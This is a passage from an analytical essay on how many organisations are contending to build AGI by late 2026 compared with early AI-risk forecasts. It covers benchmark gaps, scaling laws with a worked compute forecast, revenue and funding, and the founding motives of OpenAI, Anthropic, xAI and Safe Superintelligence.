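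At least nine developers are therefore within twelve months. Counting Alibaba would make ten, since its best model in May was only a quarter of a point below Gemini 3 Pro on Epoch AI's index. Thinking Machines, Xiaomi and InclusionAI (owned by the Chinese payments company Ant Group) scored one or two points below Z.ai in November and could plausibly be within twelve months too.

### Why the measured gap depends on the test

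Moonshot's place among the four developers within six months of the leader is the least certain. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at one kind of programming in July, although American estimates had put China six to twelve months behind. Kimi K3 was three points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index.

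In the autumn, Artificial Analysis moved to a new version of its index, and the gap looked much larger. LLMBase's *AI Model Ranking (LLM Leaderboard)*, which copies the scores, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first, with about 59 points, after its release in late October. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 46. The new version uses different tests, so Moonshot may not have fallen further behind, but the change shows that a developer can be close to the leader on one set of tests and well behind on another.

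Estimates of how far open-weight models in general lag behind closed ones vary in the same way. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed models since January 2026, with an average gap of eight points on its index. But Epoch AI also reports that the record on that index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, gaining eight points takes nearly seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives lags of six to seven months for computer hacking and about seven months for understanding furniture assembly.

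*How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests, eight of them private, and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to do well on a public test, deliberately or by accident. Epoch AI reports some evidence that open-weight developers do this more aggressively, so its own index may make them look closer to the frontier than they are.

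If eight to ten months is the better estimate, Moonshot drops out of the six-month group, leaving only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Some of the weaker Chinese developers would probably drop out of the twelve-month group too.

### The counts side by side

| Definition | Number | Date | Source and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has trained a model with over 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 12, or at least 13 with Alibaba | Mid-2025, later addition for Alibaba | Epoch AI: published figures and estimates |
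| Signed the Seoul commitments | 20 | February 2025 | UK government: voluntary signatures |
| Signed the EU code | 21, plus xAI for one chapter | September 2026 | European Commission: voluntary signatures |
| Founded since 2020 and has raised $1 billion | At least 9, of which 8 still compete | Early 2026 | Sum of announced funding |
| Within twelve months of the leader | At least 9 | Early December 2026 | Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI: best score against the record a year earlier |
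| Within six months of the leader | About 4 | Early December 2026 | Artificial Analysis: best score against the record six months earlier |

The lists overlap less than one might expect. Together with the 12 developers in the November comparison of open-weight models, they contain 46 different organisations. Only Anthropic and xAI meet every definition that allows for a twelve-month lag, and xAI does so with a partial signature. OpenAI and Google fail only the start-up definition, because they are too old.

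None of these definitions measures attempts to build AGI well, since a company can sign a safety code or train a large model without trying to build it. Black Forest Labs, for example, makes image generators. Most of the 72 attempts in the 2020 survey were too small to appear on any of the lists, and there are probably more attempts now.

The twelve-month group is the best available list of *contenders*: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Moonshot, xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Tencent. Each has capable staff, a lot of computing power and a method that has already worked. The list rests on the assumption that AGI will come from something like today's models. It also leaves out any developer that keeps its best work private, so Safe Superintelligence could be a contender without outsiders knowing. A billion dollars gives a start-up the means to become a contender, but Reflection's score suggests it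 hasn't become one yet.

If takeoff lasts more than a year, all nine contenders, and perhaps several others, could be *projects that matter at takeoff*. If it lasts six months, only about four could be, and if it lasts two weeks, there may be one or two. In June, OpenAI led Anthropic by 0.3 points, which is about a week of progress at the usual rate. Yudkowsky had imagined a leader seven days ahead of its nearest competitor, which is about the same gap. But 0.3 points is far smaller than the margin of error, so OpenAI may not have been ahead.

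### Number and type of organisation

Few early texts gave a number, but their scenarios usually had one leading project or a few. Naudé and Dimitri's "half a dozen or so" falls between the six-month and twelve-month counts, and six developers scored above 50 on the Artificial Analysis index in mid-July. But half a dozen was far too low as a forecast of how many organisations would have the money for a serious attempt.

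Christiano's "handful of competing factions" also holds up better than it might seem, because he expected groups to form coalitions in wartime. Five of the nine contenders are American and four are Chinese, so there would be two factions if each government brought its own companies together. Neither government has done so, and the companies in each country still compete fiercely with one another.

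All nine contenders are companies. Google, Meta, SpaceX and Tencent had large businesses before they had a leading AI model, while the other five started as AI laboratories. No university is close to the front. The highest-scoring academic developer in the November comparison, the Institute of Foundation Models at a university in Abu Dhabi, scored 18 points to Moonshot's 46. Aramco, which is mostly owned by the Saudi state, is counted among the developers with very large models but is not a contender.

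In 2013, Yudkowsky suggested four places where the successful project might be based. Two of them look like good guesses, since DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and Google is one of the three leaders. OpenAI and Anthropic come closest to the small, safety-minded team that the Singularity Institute wanted to be, but both became leaders only after growing into very large companies.

### Money

In 2008, Yudkowsky gave $100 million as an example of a sum that would be hard to raise. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, or more than $100 million a day. At that rate, the $400,000 in the Singularity Institute's matching challenge would cover about five minutes of computing.

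Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023, and its annualised spending has grown about 90-fold in three years. A developer behind the leaders that raised $2 billion in 2025 could pay for less than three weeks of computing at Anthropic's current rate. Many more organisations are well funded by the standards of 2008 than by those of the current leaders.

Revenue is also concentrated, with China's six leading AI companies together earning about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had between 20% and 30% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the laboratories inside Google and Meta had roughly another 15%, so these five developers had perhaps 35% to 45%. Most of the world's AI chips were used for other things, such as choosing advertisements or running other companies' models, and some of their owners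 could use them to train a large model instead.

The early writers didn't foresee that dozens of organisations would have hundreds of millions of dollars to spend on general-purpose AI, or that the leaders would spend so much more that these organisations would look small.

### Secrecy

The team in Yudkowsky's basement scenario planned to work in secret. Today's leading developers sell access to their models to anyone who pays, so outsiders can test them within hours of release, but the developers keep private how they made them. Epoch AI found 33 very large models and considers the estimates of computing power precise for only nine, none of which came from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

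Many of the followers give their models away. The November comparison includes open-weight models from 12 developers. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, describes the open-weight market as far more crowded than the closed one, which has four substantive providers. Followers lose less by giving their models away, because few customers would pay a high price for a model that isn't the best.

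Open weights raise the same counting problem as Goertzel's OpenCog. The November comparison lists 29 companies that offer access to Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Only Z.ai trained it, so the other 28 are not contenders, but each has a working copy of a system that was less than a year behind the best, and could train it further. Small models spread even more widely. Epoch AI found in 2025 that a home computer's graphics card could run a model as good as the world's best from a year or less before.

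Safe Superintelligence is the modern laboratory that looks most like the secret project of the early texts.

### Closeness of rivals

Recent leads have been at the short end of Bostrom's range of a few months to a few years, and first place on the Artificial Analysis index has changed repeatedly. Anthropic held it in July, and Google held it after the release of Gemini 4 Carbon. By late November, *モデル比較*, Artificial Analysis' comparison of all leading models, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the highest-ranked model from another developer.

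Nine developers reached the same level within a year of each other. This fits Hanson's picture of shared improvements much better than Yudkowsky's picture of incompatible designs, although Hanson didn't expect so few groups to do most of the work.

### Whether the early writers were wrong about the number

Having three or four developers within six months of the frontier is consistent with the few leading projects in Yudkowsky's local takeoff, and with the several that Bostrom expected if takeoff was slow. Calling the early writers simply wrong ignores the difference between the leading developers and the followers.

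Early writers don't deserve much credit for expecting only a few leaders, because almost any field has only a few if the definition is strict enough. Epoch AI defines a "frontier" model as one that was in the top five by training compute when it was released. Under that definition, even if there were a thousand well-funded developers, no more than five could have a model in the top five at once. Counting the developers within a certain number of months of the leader is a fairer test, because the definition doesn't limit the count. If 30 developers were within six months of the leader, the early picture would have been wrong about the leaders too, but there are not that many.

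The early writers' bigger mistake was about the projects behind the leader. They knew that other people were trying to build AGI, but mostly pictured small, poorly funded teams with doubtful theories. They did not foresee that five or more companies would have working systems less than a year behind the leader's, or that dozens more would have the money to train their own model.

In the future that early AI risk writing expected, losing the one good project might have delayed AGI by many years. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all stopped work tomorrow, the remaining developers could probably match today's best public models within about a year. They might take longer than the measured gaps suggest, because they could no longer learn from the leaders' new models, but several would have the people and computers to continue.

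## Why so many entered

Early writers thought a shortage of ideas, interest or time would keep the number of serious AGI projects small. Few considered that the method might be public and its results predictable, or that AI well short of AGI might sell for tens of billions of dollars a year. They also gave little thought to how people who feared a single winner might react. In several cases, those people started another project.

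### A public method with predictable results

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, and its *loss* measures how bad its predictions are. A loss of 2 is equivalent to choosing among about 7.4 (*e*²) equally likely tokens. A *scaling law* is an equation that relates the loss to the model's size and to the data and computing power used in training.

Researchers had noticed such regularities long before language models became a business. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) mentions work from 1993 and 2017. In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University published the best-known version, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that the loss fell along smooth curves. Doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%, as long as there was enough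 data. The network's shape, such as its width and depth, hardly mattered within a wide range. A new team could therefore copy a standard design and spend its money making it bigger.

Two years later, DeepMind researchers revised the recipe. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to the results:

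*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>*α*</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>*β*</sup>

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from having too small a model, and the third is the extra loss from training it on too little text. Training takes about 6*ND* operations, so a team with a fixed budget has to choose between a bigger model and more text.

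Kaplan and colleagues had advised a team with ten times as much computing power to make its model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of text should grow about equally, each by a factor of roughly 3.2. They tested this by training a model called Chinchilla with about as much computing power as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests and needed less computing power to run.

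The 2022 numbers needed correcting too. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a graph and fitted the formula again. The original fit implied that about 70 tokens per parameter was best, although Chinchilla was trained on 20, and the new fit gave about 20. The original fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding in the published figures had made the errors worse. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the advice to increase model size and training data together held up well.

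These corrections changed how best to use a training budget, but not the finding that a larger budget gives a lower loss. Developers now often break the 20-token rule on purpose. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the rule gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but a smaller model trained for longer costs less to run for customers.

### Forecasting a run ten times larger

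A team that has trained one model may want to know what ten times the computing power would achieve. With the corrected numbers, the formula is *L* = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*<sup>0.3478</sup> + 2085.43/*D*<sup>0.3658</sup>.

1. The existing model has 10 billion parameters, and the team trained it on 200 billion tokens. That took 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, which would cost about $17,000 on rented H100 processors at $2 an hour.
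2. The formula gives it a loss of 1.817 + 0.160 + 0.153, or about 2.13.
3. For ten times the computing power, the team multiplies both the parameters and the tokens by about 3.16. The new model would have 31.6 billion parameters and 632 billion tokens of text.
4. The formula gives this model a loss of 1.817 + 0.107 + 0.101, or about 2.03.

The larger model's uncertainty about each token would be equivalent to choosing among about 7.6 equally likely tokens instead of 8.4. The team learns this before it spends the $170,000. In practice, it would fit the formula to several small runs of its own, because the formula's numbers depend on the training text and on how the model splits it into tokens.

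Marin, an open research project, predicted the final loss of a run of roughly this size to within 0.2%. It made the prediction with 1/300 of the run's computing power and published it beforehand. OpenAI had made a similar prediction with much more money at stake. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used no more than a ten-thousandth of the computing power. If GPT-4 cost $100 million to train, each of those models cost $10,000 or less.

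Forecasts like these changed what a team could offer investors. In 2007 Goertzel could show them only a partly written program and his own forecast, and they had little way of checking either. A team that trains language models can show a curve fitted to the results of its small training runs, a price for the chips and a list of published papers that explain the method. Investors can ask any experienced engineer whether the plan makes sense. The team needs skill and money, but it doesn't need an idea that nobody else has.

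In 2023, the AI researcher Sam Bowman called such predictions "a powerful tool for driving investment", because they let a team propose a project costing many millions of dollars with reasonable confidence that the result would be valuable (quoted in Willison 2023).

That confidence goes somewhat beyond what scaling laws can support. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, fitted the 2022 formula to small runs and used it to predict runs with up to 50 times more computing power. The predictions were noticeably less accurate than the formula's fit to the small runs. Li and Maddison's own, more complicated model worked at up to 1,000 times the computing power. Predicting ten times beyond the fitted runs is safer. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), a run with eight times the largest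 budget used in the fit landed almost exactly on the predicted curve.

Predicting what a model will be able to do is harder than predicting its loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18. On the others it jumped, fell, wandered or showed no trend. But *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports forecasts of test accuracy that were off by less than three percentage points on average, for runs up to 6.7 times larger. Scaling laws also don't predict how much customers will pay, so early investors in language models were also betting that lower loss would keep leading to products people wanted to buy.

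### A method that seemed to favour Google

Predictable scaling also makes money more important, so it doesn't by itself produce many contenders. With the corrected formula, halving the part of the loss that training can remove takes nearly 50 times the computing power. That might have left only a few rich companies able to keep going.

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects emails from OpenAI's founders that became public during Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, told Musk that AI still lacked key ideas, and that talented people mattered more than large clusters of computers. By July 2017 his view had changed, and he wrote that the earliest and simplest ideas about neural networks had been right all along and had only needed modern hardware. He still thought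 several ideas were missing, but expected researchers to find them once they had enough computers to run the experiments.

Sutskever also explained why universities were dropping out. A large cluster had once let Google run more experiments than a university, but not bigger ones, so academics could compete. Once engineers learned to spread a single experiment over hundreds of processors, a lab needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger to compete.

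In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who ran AI at Musk's car company Tesla, was pessimistic about OpenAI's chances against Google. He suspected that computing power would be necessary for AGI and might even be enough. New ideas gave OpenAI little protection, because others could copy a published algorithm almost immediately and Google could use it on a much larger scale. Musk told OpenAI's leaders that without drastic action everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance". Karpathy proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla and funding the research by selling self-driving cars. He saw no other way to reach Google's scale within a decade.

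Karpathy was largely right about the method. He was wrong about the money, because he didn't expect the models themselves to earn so much.

### Income before AGI

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and began selling subscriptions the following February. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026. Their combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in about eight months.

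The latest revenue figures are higher, but uneven. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $50 billion in early October. *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that it was still about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below the company's projections for the quarter. Anthropic reported $81 billion as of 31 October.

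OpenAI was earning far more than Anthropic in early 2025, but Anthropic earned enough while behind to keep competing, and then took the lead.

Investors could draw the obvious lesson. These are some of the early or unusually large rounds raised by newer developers, according to funding announcements and press reports:

| Developer | Date | Amount | On sale at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2021 | $124 million | Nothing |
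| Mistral | June 2023 | €105 million | Nothing |
| Moonshot | February 2024 | More than $1 billion | A chatbot |
| xAI | May 2024 | $6 billion | A chatbot |
| Safe Superintelligence | September 2024 | $1 billion | Nothing |
| Thinking Machines Lab | July 2025 | $2 billion | Nothing |

Four of the six had nothing to sell, so their investors were relying on the founders' reputations and on what other companies' models could do. In November 2015, Musk told OpenAI's founders that $100 million would sound "hopeless" compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. Ten years later, a start-up a few months old could raise $2 billion.

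A product market has room for developers that aren't first. Many jobs, such as summarising a report or sorting customer complaints, don't need the best model, so buyers may choose a cheaper one. A large customer often wants a second supplier in case the first raises its prices or has an outage. Some governments and companies don't want to depend on an American developer, or want to run a model on their own computers. Chinese developers also have a home market where OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services.

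Even a small share of the market is now worth a lot. OpenAI and Anthropic together have annualised revenue of about $131 billion. A developer with 1% of that would receive $1.3 billion a year, enough to rent the computing power for about 90 training runs at the AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Its budget would be far smaller than the leaders', but it could keep training general-purpose models.

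Followers also pay less to reach a given level of performance. If the computing power needed halves every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated, a developer that reaches that level a year after the leader needs about 35% as much computing power. But other followers get the same saving, and competition between them lowers the price they can charge.

Some of the money came from companies that did not need the developer they backed to win. In September 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million, hoping to attract developers to its cloud service. By March 2018, according to Shivon Zilis, an adviser to OpenAI, four or five large corporations were interested in investing even if OpenAI capped their return, apparently just for access to its work. Today Amazon and Google's parent company both have billions of dollars invested in Anthropic, according to *Anthropic Says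 Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026). Google therefore helps finance one of its strongest competitors, which also rents Google's computers.

The investment firm Compound's *AI/ML & Robotics* describes a loop in which larger models make a more useful product, which brings in more money to pay for even larger models. It also criticizes the way people then applied "bigger = better" to every other field, where few teams had convincingly shown that it worked. Investors may have funded some entrants because they believed in the loop in general, rather than because they had examined the particular team closely.

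The leaders, however, have promised to spend far more than they earn. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, or about 11 years of revenue at the October rate. Nearly all of it is for computing, and about half falls due by the end of 2030. Ehsan points out that the same filing warned that growth may slow sharply. If it does, investors could become less willing to fund developers that earn much less than the leaders, and the number of contenders could fall.

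Income also can't explain the earliest entrants. Six of the nine AI start-ups founded since 2020 that raised at least a billion dollars began after ChatGPT came out, when it was clear that people wanted the product. But OpenAI started seven years before ChatGPT, as a non-profit with no product to sell.

### Fear of a single winner

In early 2015 Altman was running Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups. In the blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he warned that superhuman machine intelligence could kill everyone without being malicious, because it was pursuing some other goal. He recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as "the best thing I've seen on this topic".

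On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. Given that, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a non-profit holding the technology on behalf of the world. In June he proposed starting with seven to ten people.

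These emails are better evidence of motive than OpenAI's public announcements, because Altman wrote them before there was an organisation to promote. Musk said the whole purpose of the launch statement was to attract talented people. But the collection is incomplete and partly blacked out, and the two sides released it during their court battle. OpenAI published some of the emails to support its case.

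When OpenAI launched in December 2015, Musk and Altman presented it as a way to avoid concentrating power. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quotes an interview in which Musk asked whether people should want many AIs or a small number, and answered that "probably many is good". Elektor Magazine's *OpenAI* quotes Altman's objection, in the same interview, to a single entity "a million times more powerful than any human".

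Musk was more specific in private. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". This shows that Musk was thinking in terms of one winner, though a rival's opinion doesn't prove that DeepMind wanted one mind to rule the world.

The same fear then divided OpenAI. In 2017 the founders discussed turning it into a company, and Musk wanted control, at least at first. Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, replied in September that OpenAI's goal was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's worry that Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, might create one, but they argued against creating a structure in which Musk could become a dictator instead. They also admitted that they had let the prospect of financial returns drive their decisions during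 the negotiation.

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. Fortune (2024) reports OpenAI's complaint that Musk told its founders they would fail, then "started a competitor" and sued them. The competitor was xAI, which he announced in July 2023. He said at the launch that he would have paused work on superintelligence if he could, but since that seemed unrealistic, he would try to build it well. He had earlier described his plan as a third option besides Google and the OpenAI-Microsoft partnership. By 2024 the fear was that OpenAI would win. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes a court filing in which Musk accused OpenAI and Microsoft of building "a for-profit monopoly".

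Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI by early 2021. They have said they wanted to make safety central while building large models, and that they trusted one another to do so more than they trusted OpenAI's leadership. The company has also argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for safety-focused developers to be at the frontier. This argument mainly reflects a fear that the leading developer will be careless, not that it will rule the world. The founders also knew how well scaling worked, since four of them, Kaplan, McCandlish, Tom Brown and Amodei, were among the ten people who wrote the 2020 scaling-law paper.

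Safe Superintelligence fits the pattern least well. Sutskever and two others founded it in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI. They said it would have one product, a safe superintelligence, and its structure would protect the work from short-term commercial pressure. They were trying to avoid the product market that had made so many other developers possible, though they still depended on investors who hoped for a return.

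### Whether risk writing added entrants

Altman wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky may have done more than anyone else to speed up AGI. He credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in the subject, helping DeepMind get funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing an opponent of his company, but other evidence supports parts of his account.

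DeepMind co-founders Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke at the Singularity Institute's 2010 conference, where they hoped to meet Peter Thiel, one of the institute's main donors. Thiel became an early investor in DeepMind. Tallinn, another donor, also invested in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Musk publicly recommended *Superintelligence* in August 2014, over a year before he helped found OpenAI.

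One argument is that risk writing unintentionally encouraged new AGI projects, although Yudkowsky and Bostrom had wanted to avoid a crowded race. Risk writers told readers that AGI was possible and that whoever built it first might control the future. A wealthy reader who accepted this and didn't trust the current leader had a strong reason to compete. Each new project then gave other people someone new to distrust. Google's purchase of DeepMind helped bring about OpenAI, and dissatisfaction with OpenAI led to Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence.

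Musk, for one, preferred many AIs from the start, so more entrants were a success by his standard. The charge applies to those who wanted one careful project, or at least a long lead for whichever project came first.

One objection is that the money would have attracted competitors anyway. Google and Facebook were already spending so much on AI in 2015 that Musk thought $100 million would look hopeless. Of the nine current contenders, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI came directly out of worries about who would control AGI or how carefully they would build it, and Google's AGI effort did partly, through DeepMind. There is no sign that such worries had much to do with the entry of Meta, Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek or Tencent, and they don't explain most of the dozens of smaller developers.

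The sceptic can also point out that several ordinary technology companies were training very large language models before ChatGPT, when no one had yet shown that such models could earn billions. Hoffmann and colleagues list five of the largest models of early 2022, which came from OpenAI, DeepMind, Google, the Israeli company AI21 Labs, and Microsoft working with Nvidia.

But the same list also suggests that OpenAI influenced other developers. Hoffmann and colleagues note that many had followed OpenAI's 2020 scaling paper and the training set-up it used for GPT-3. Three of the other four models on the list used roughly the same amount of training text as GPT-3. OpenAI later released ChatGPT, while Google had not yet opened its comparable technology to the public. Without OpenAI, others would probably have found out that scaling worked and that people would pay for the results, but perhaps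 not so soon.

Risk writing probably brought the rush forward, perhaps by a few years, and strongly affected which organisations lead it. It probably had much less effect on how many would eventually enter. All three current leaders have some connection to risk writing, but most of the followers entered for reasons that would have existed without it.

### Who saw it coming before 2020

Several people foresaw parts of this. In 2008, Hanson expected improvements to be shared, and in 2011 he expected progress from old methods on cheaper hardware. Also in 2011, Goertzel predicted an "AGI Sputnik moment" that would set off a rush of funding, and Muehlhauser and Salamon forecast a similar rush in 2012. ChatGPT later set off much the same rush as Goertzel had predicted.

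Christiano came close to describing the business in 2014, when he argued that selling a technology is more profitable than hoarding it. Naudé and Dimitri recognized in 2019 that a prize for achieving something short of AGI would attract more teams, but they did not foresee how many.

The clearest forecast of the funding loop came privately in July 2017, when Sutskever told Musk and Brockman that OpenAI's need for money would grow in "lockstep with increased magnitude of results", so OpenAI would have to use each success to fund the next step. He guessed that the hardware for AGI would ultimately cost less than $10 billion, which is about what Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026.

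On 31 January 2018, Musk warned that everyone but Google was heading for irrelevance. Brockman answered the same day that he and Sutskever had been persuading reputable people that AGI could arrive within ten years. He said some of those people were willing to donate, but there was a "very large appetite for investments".
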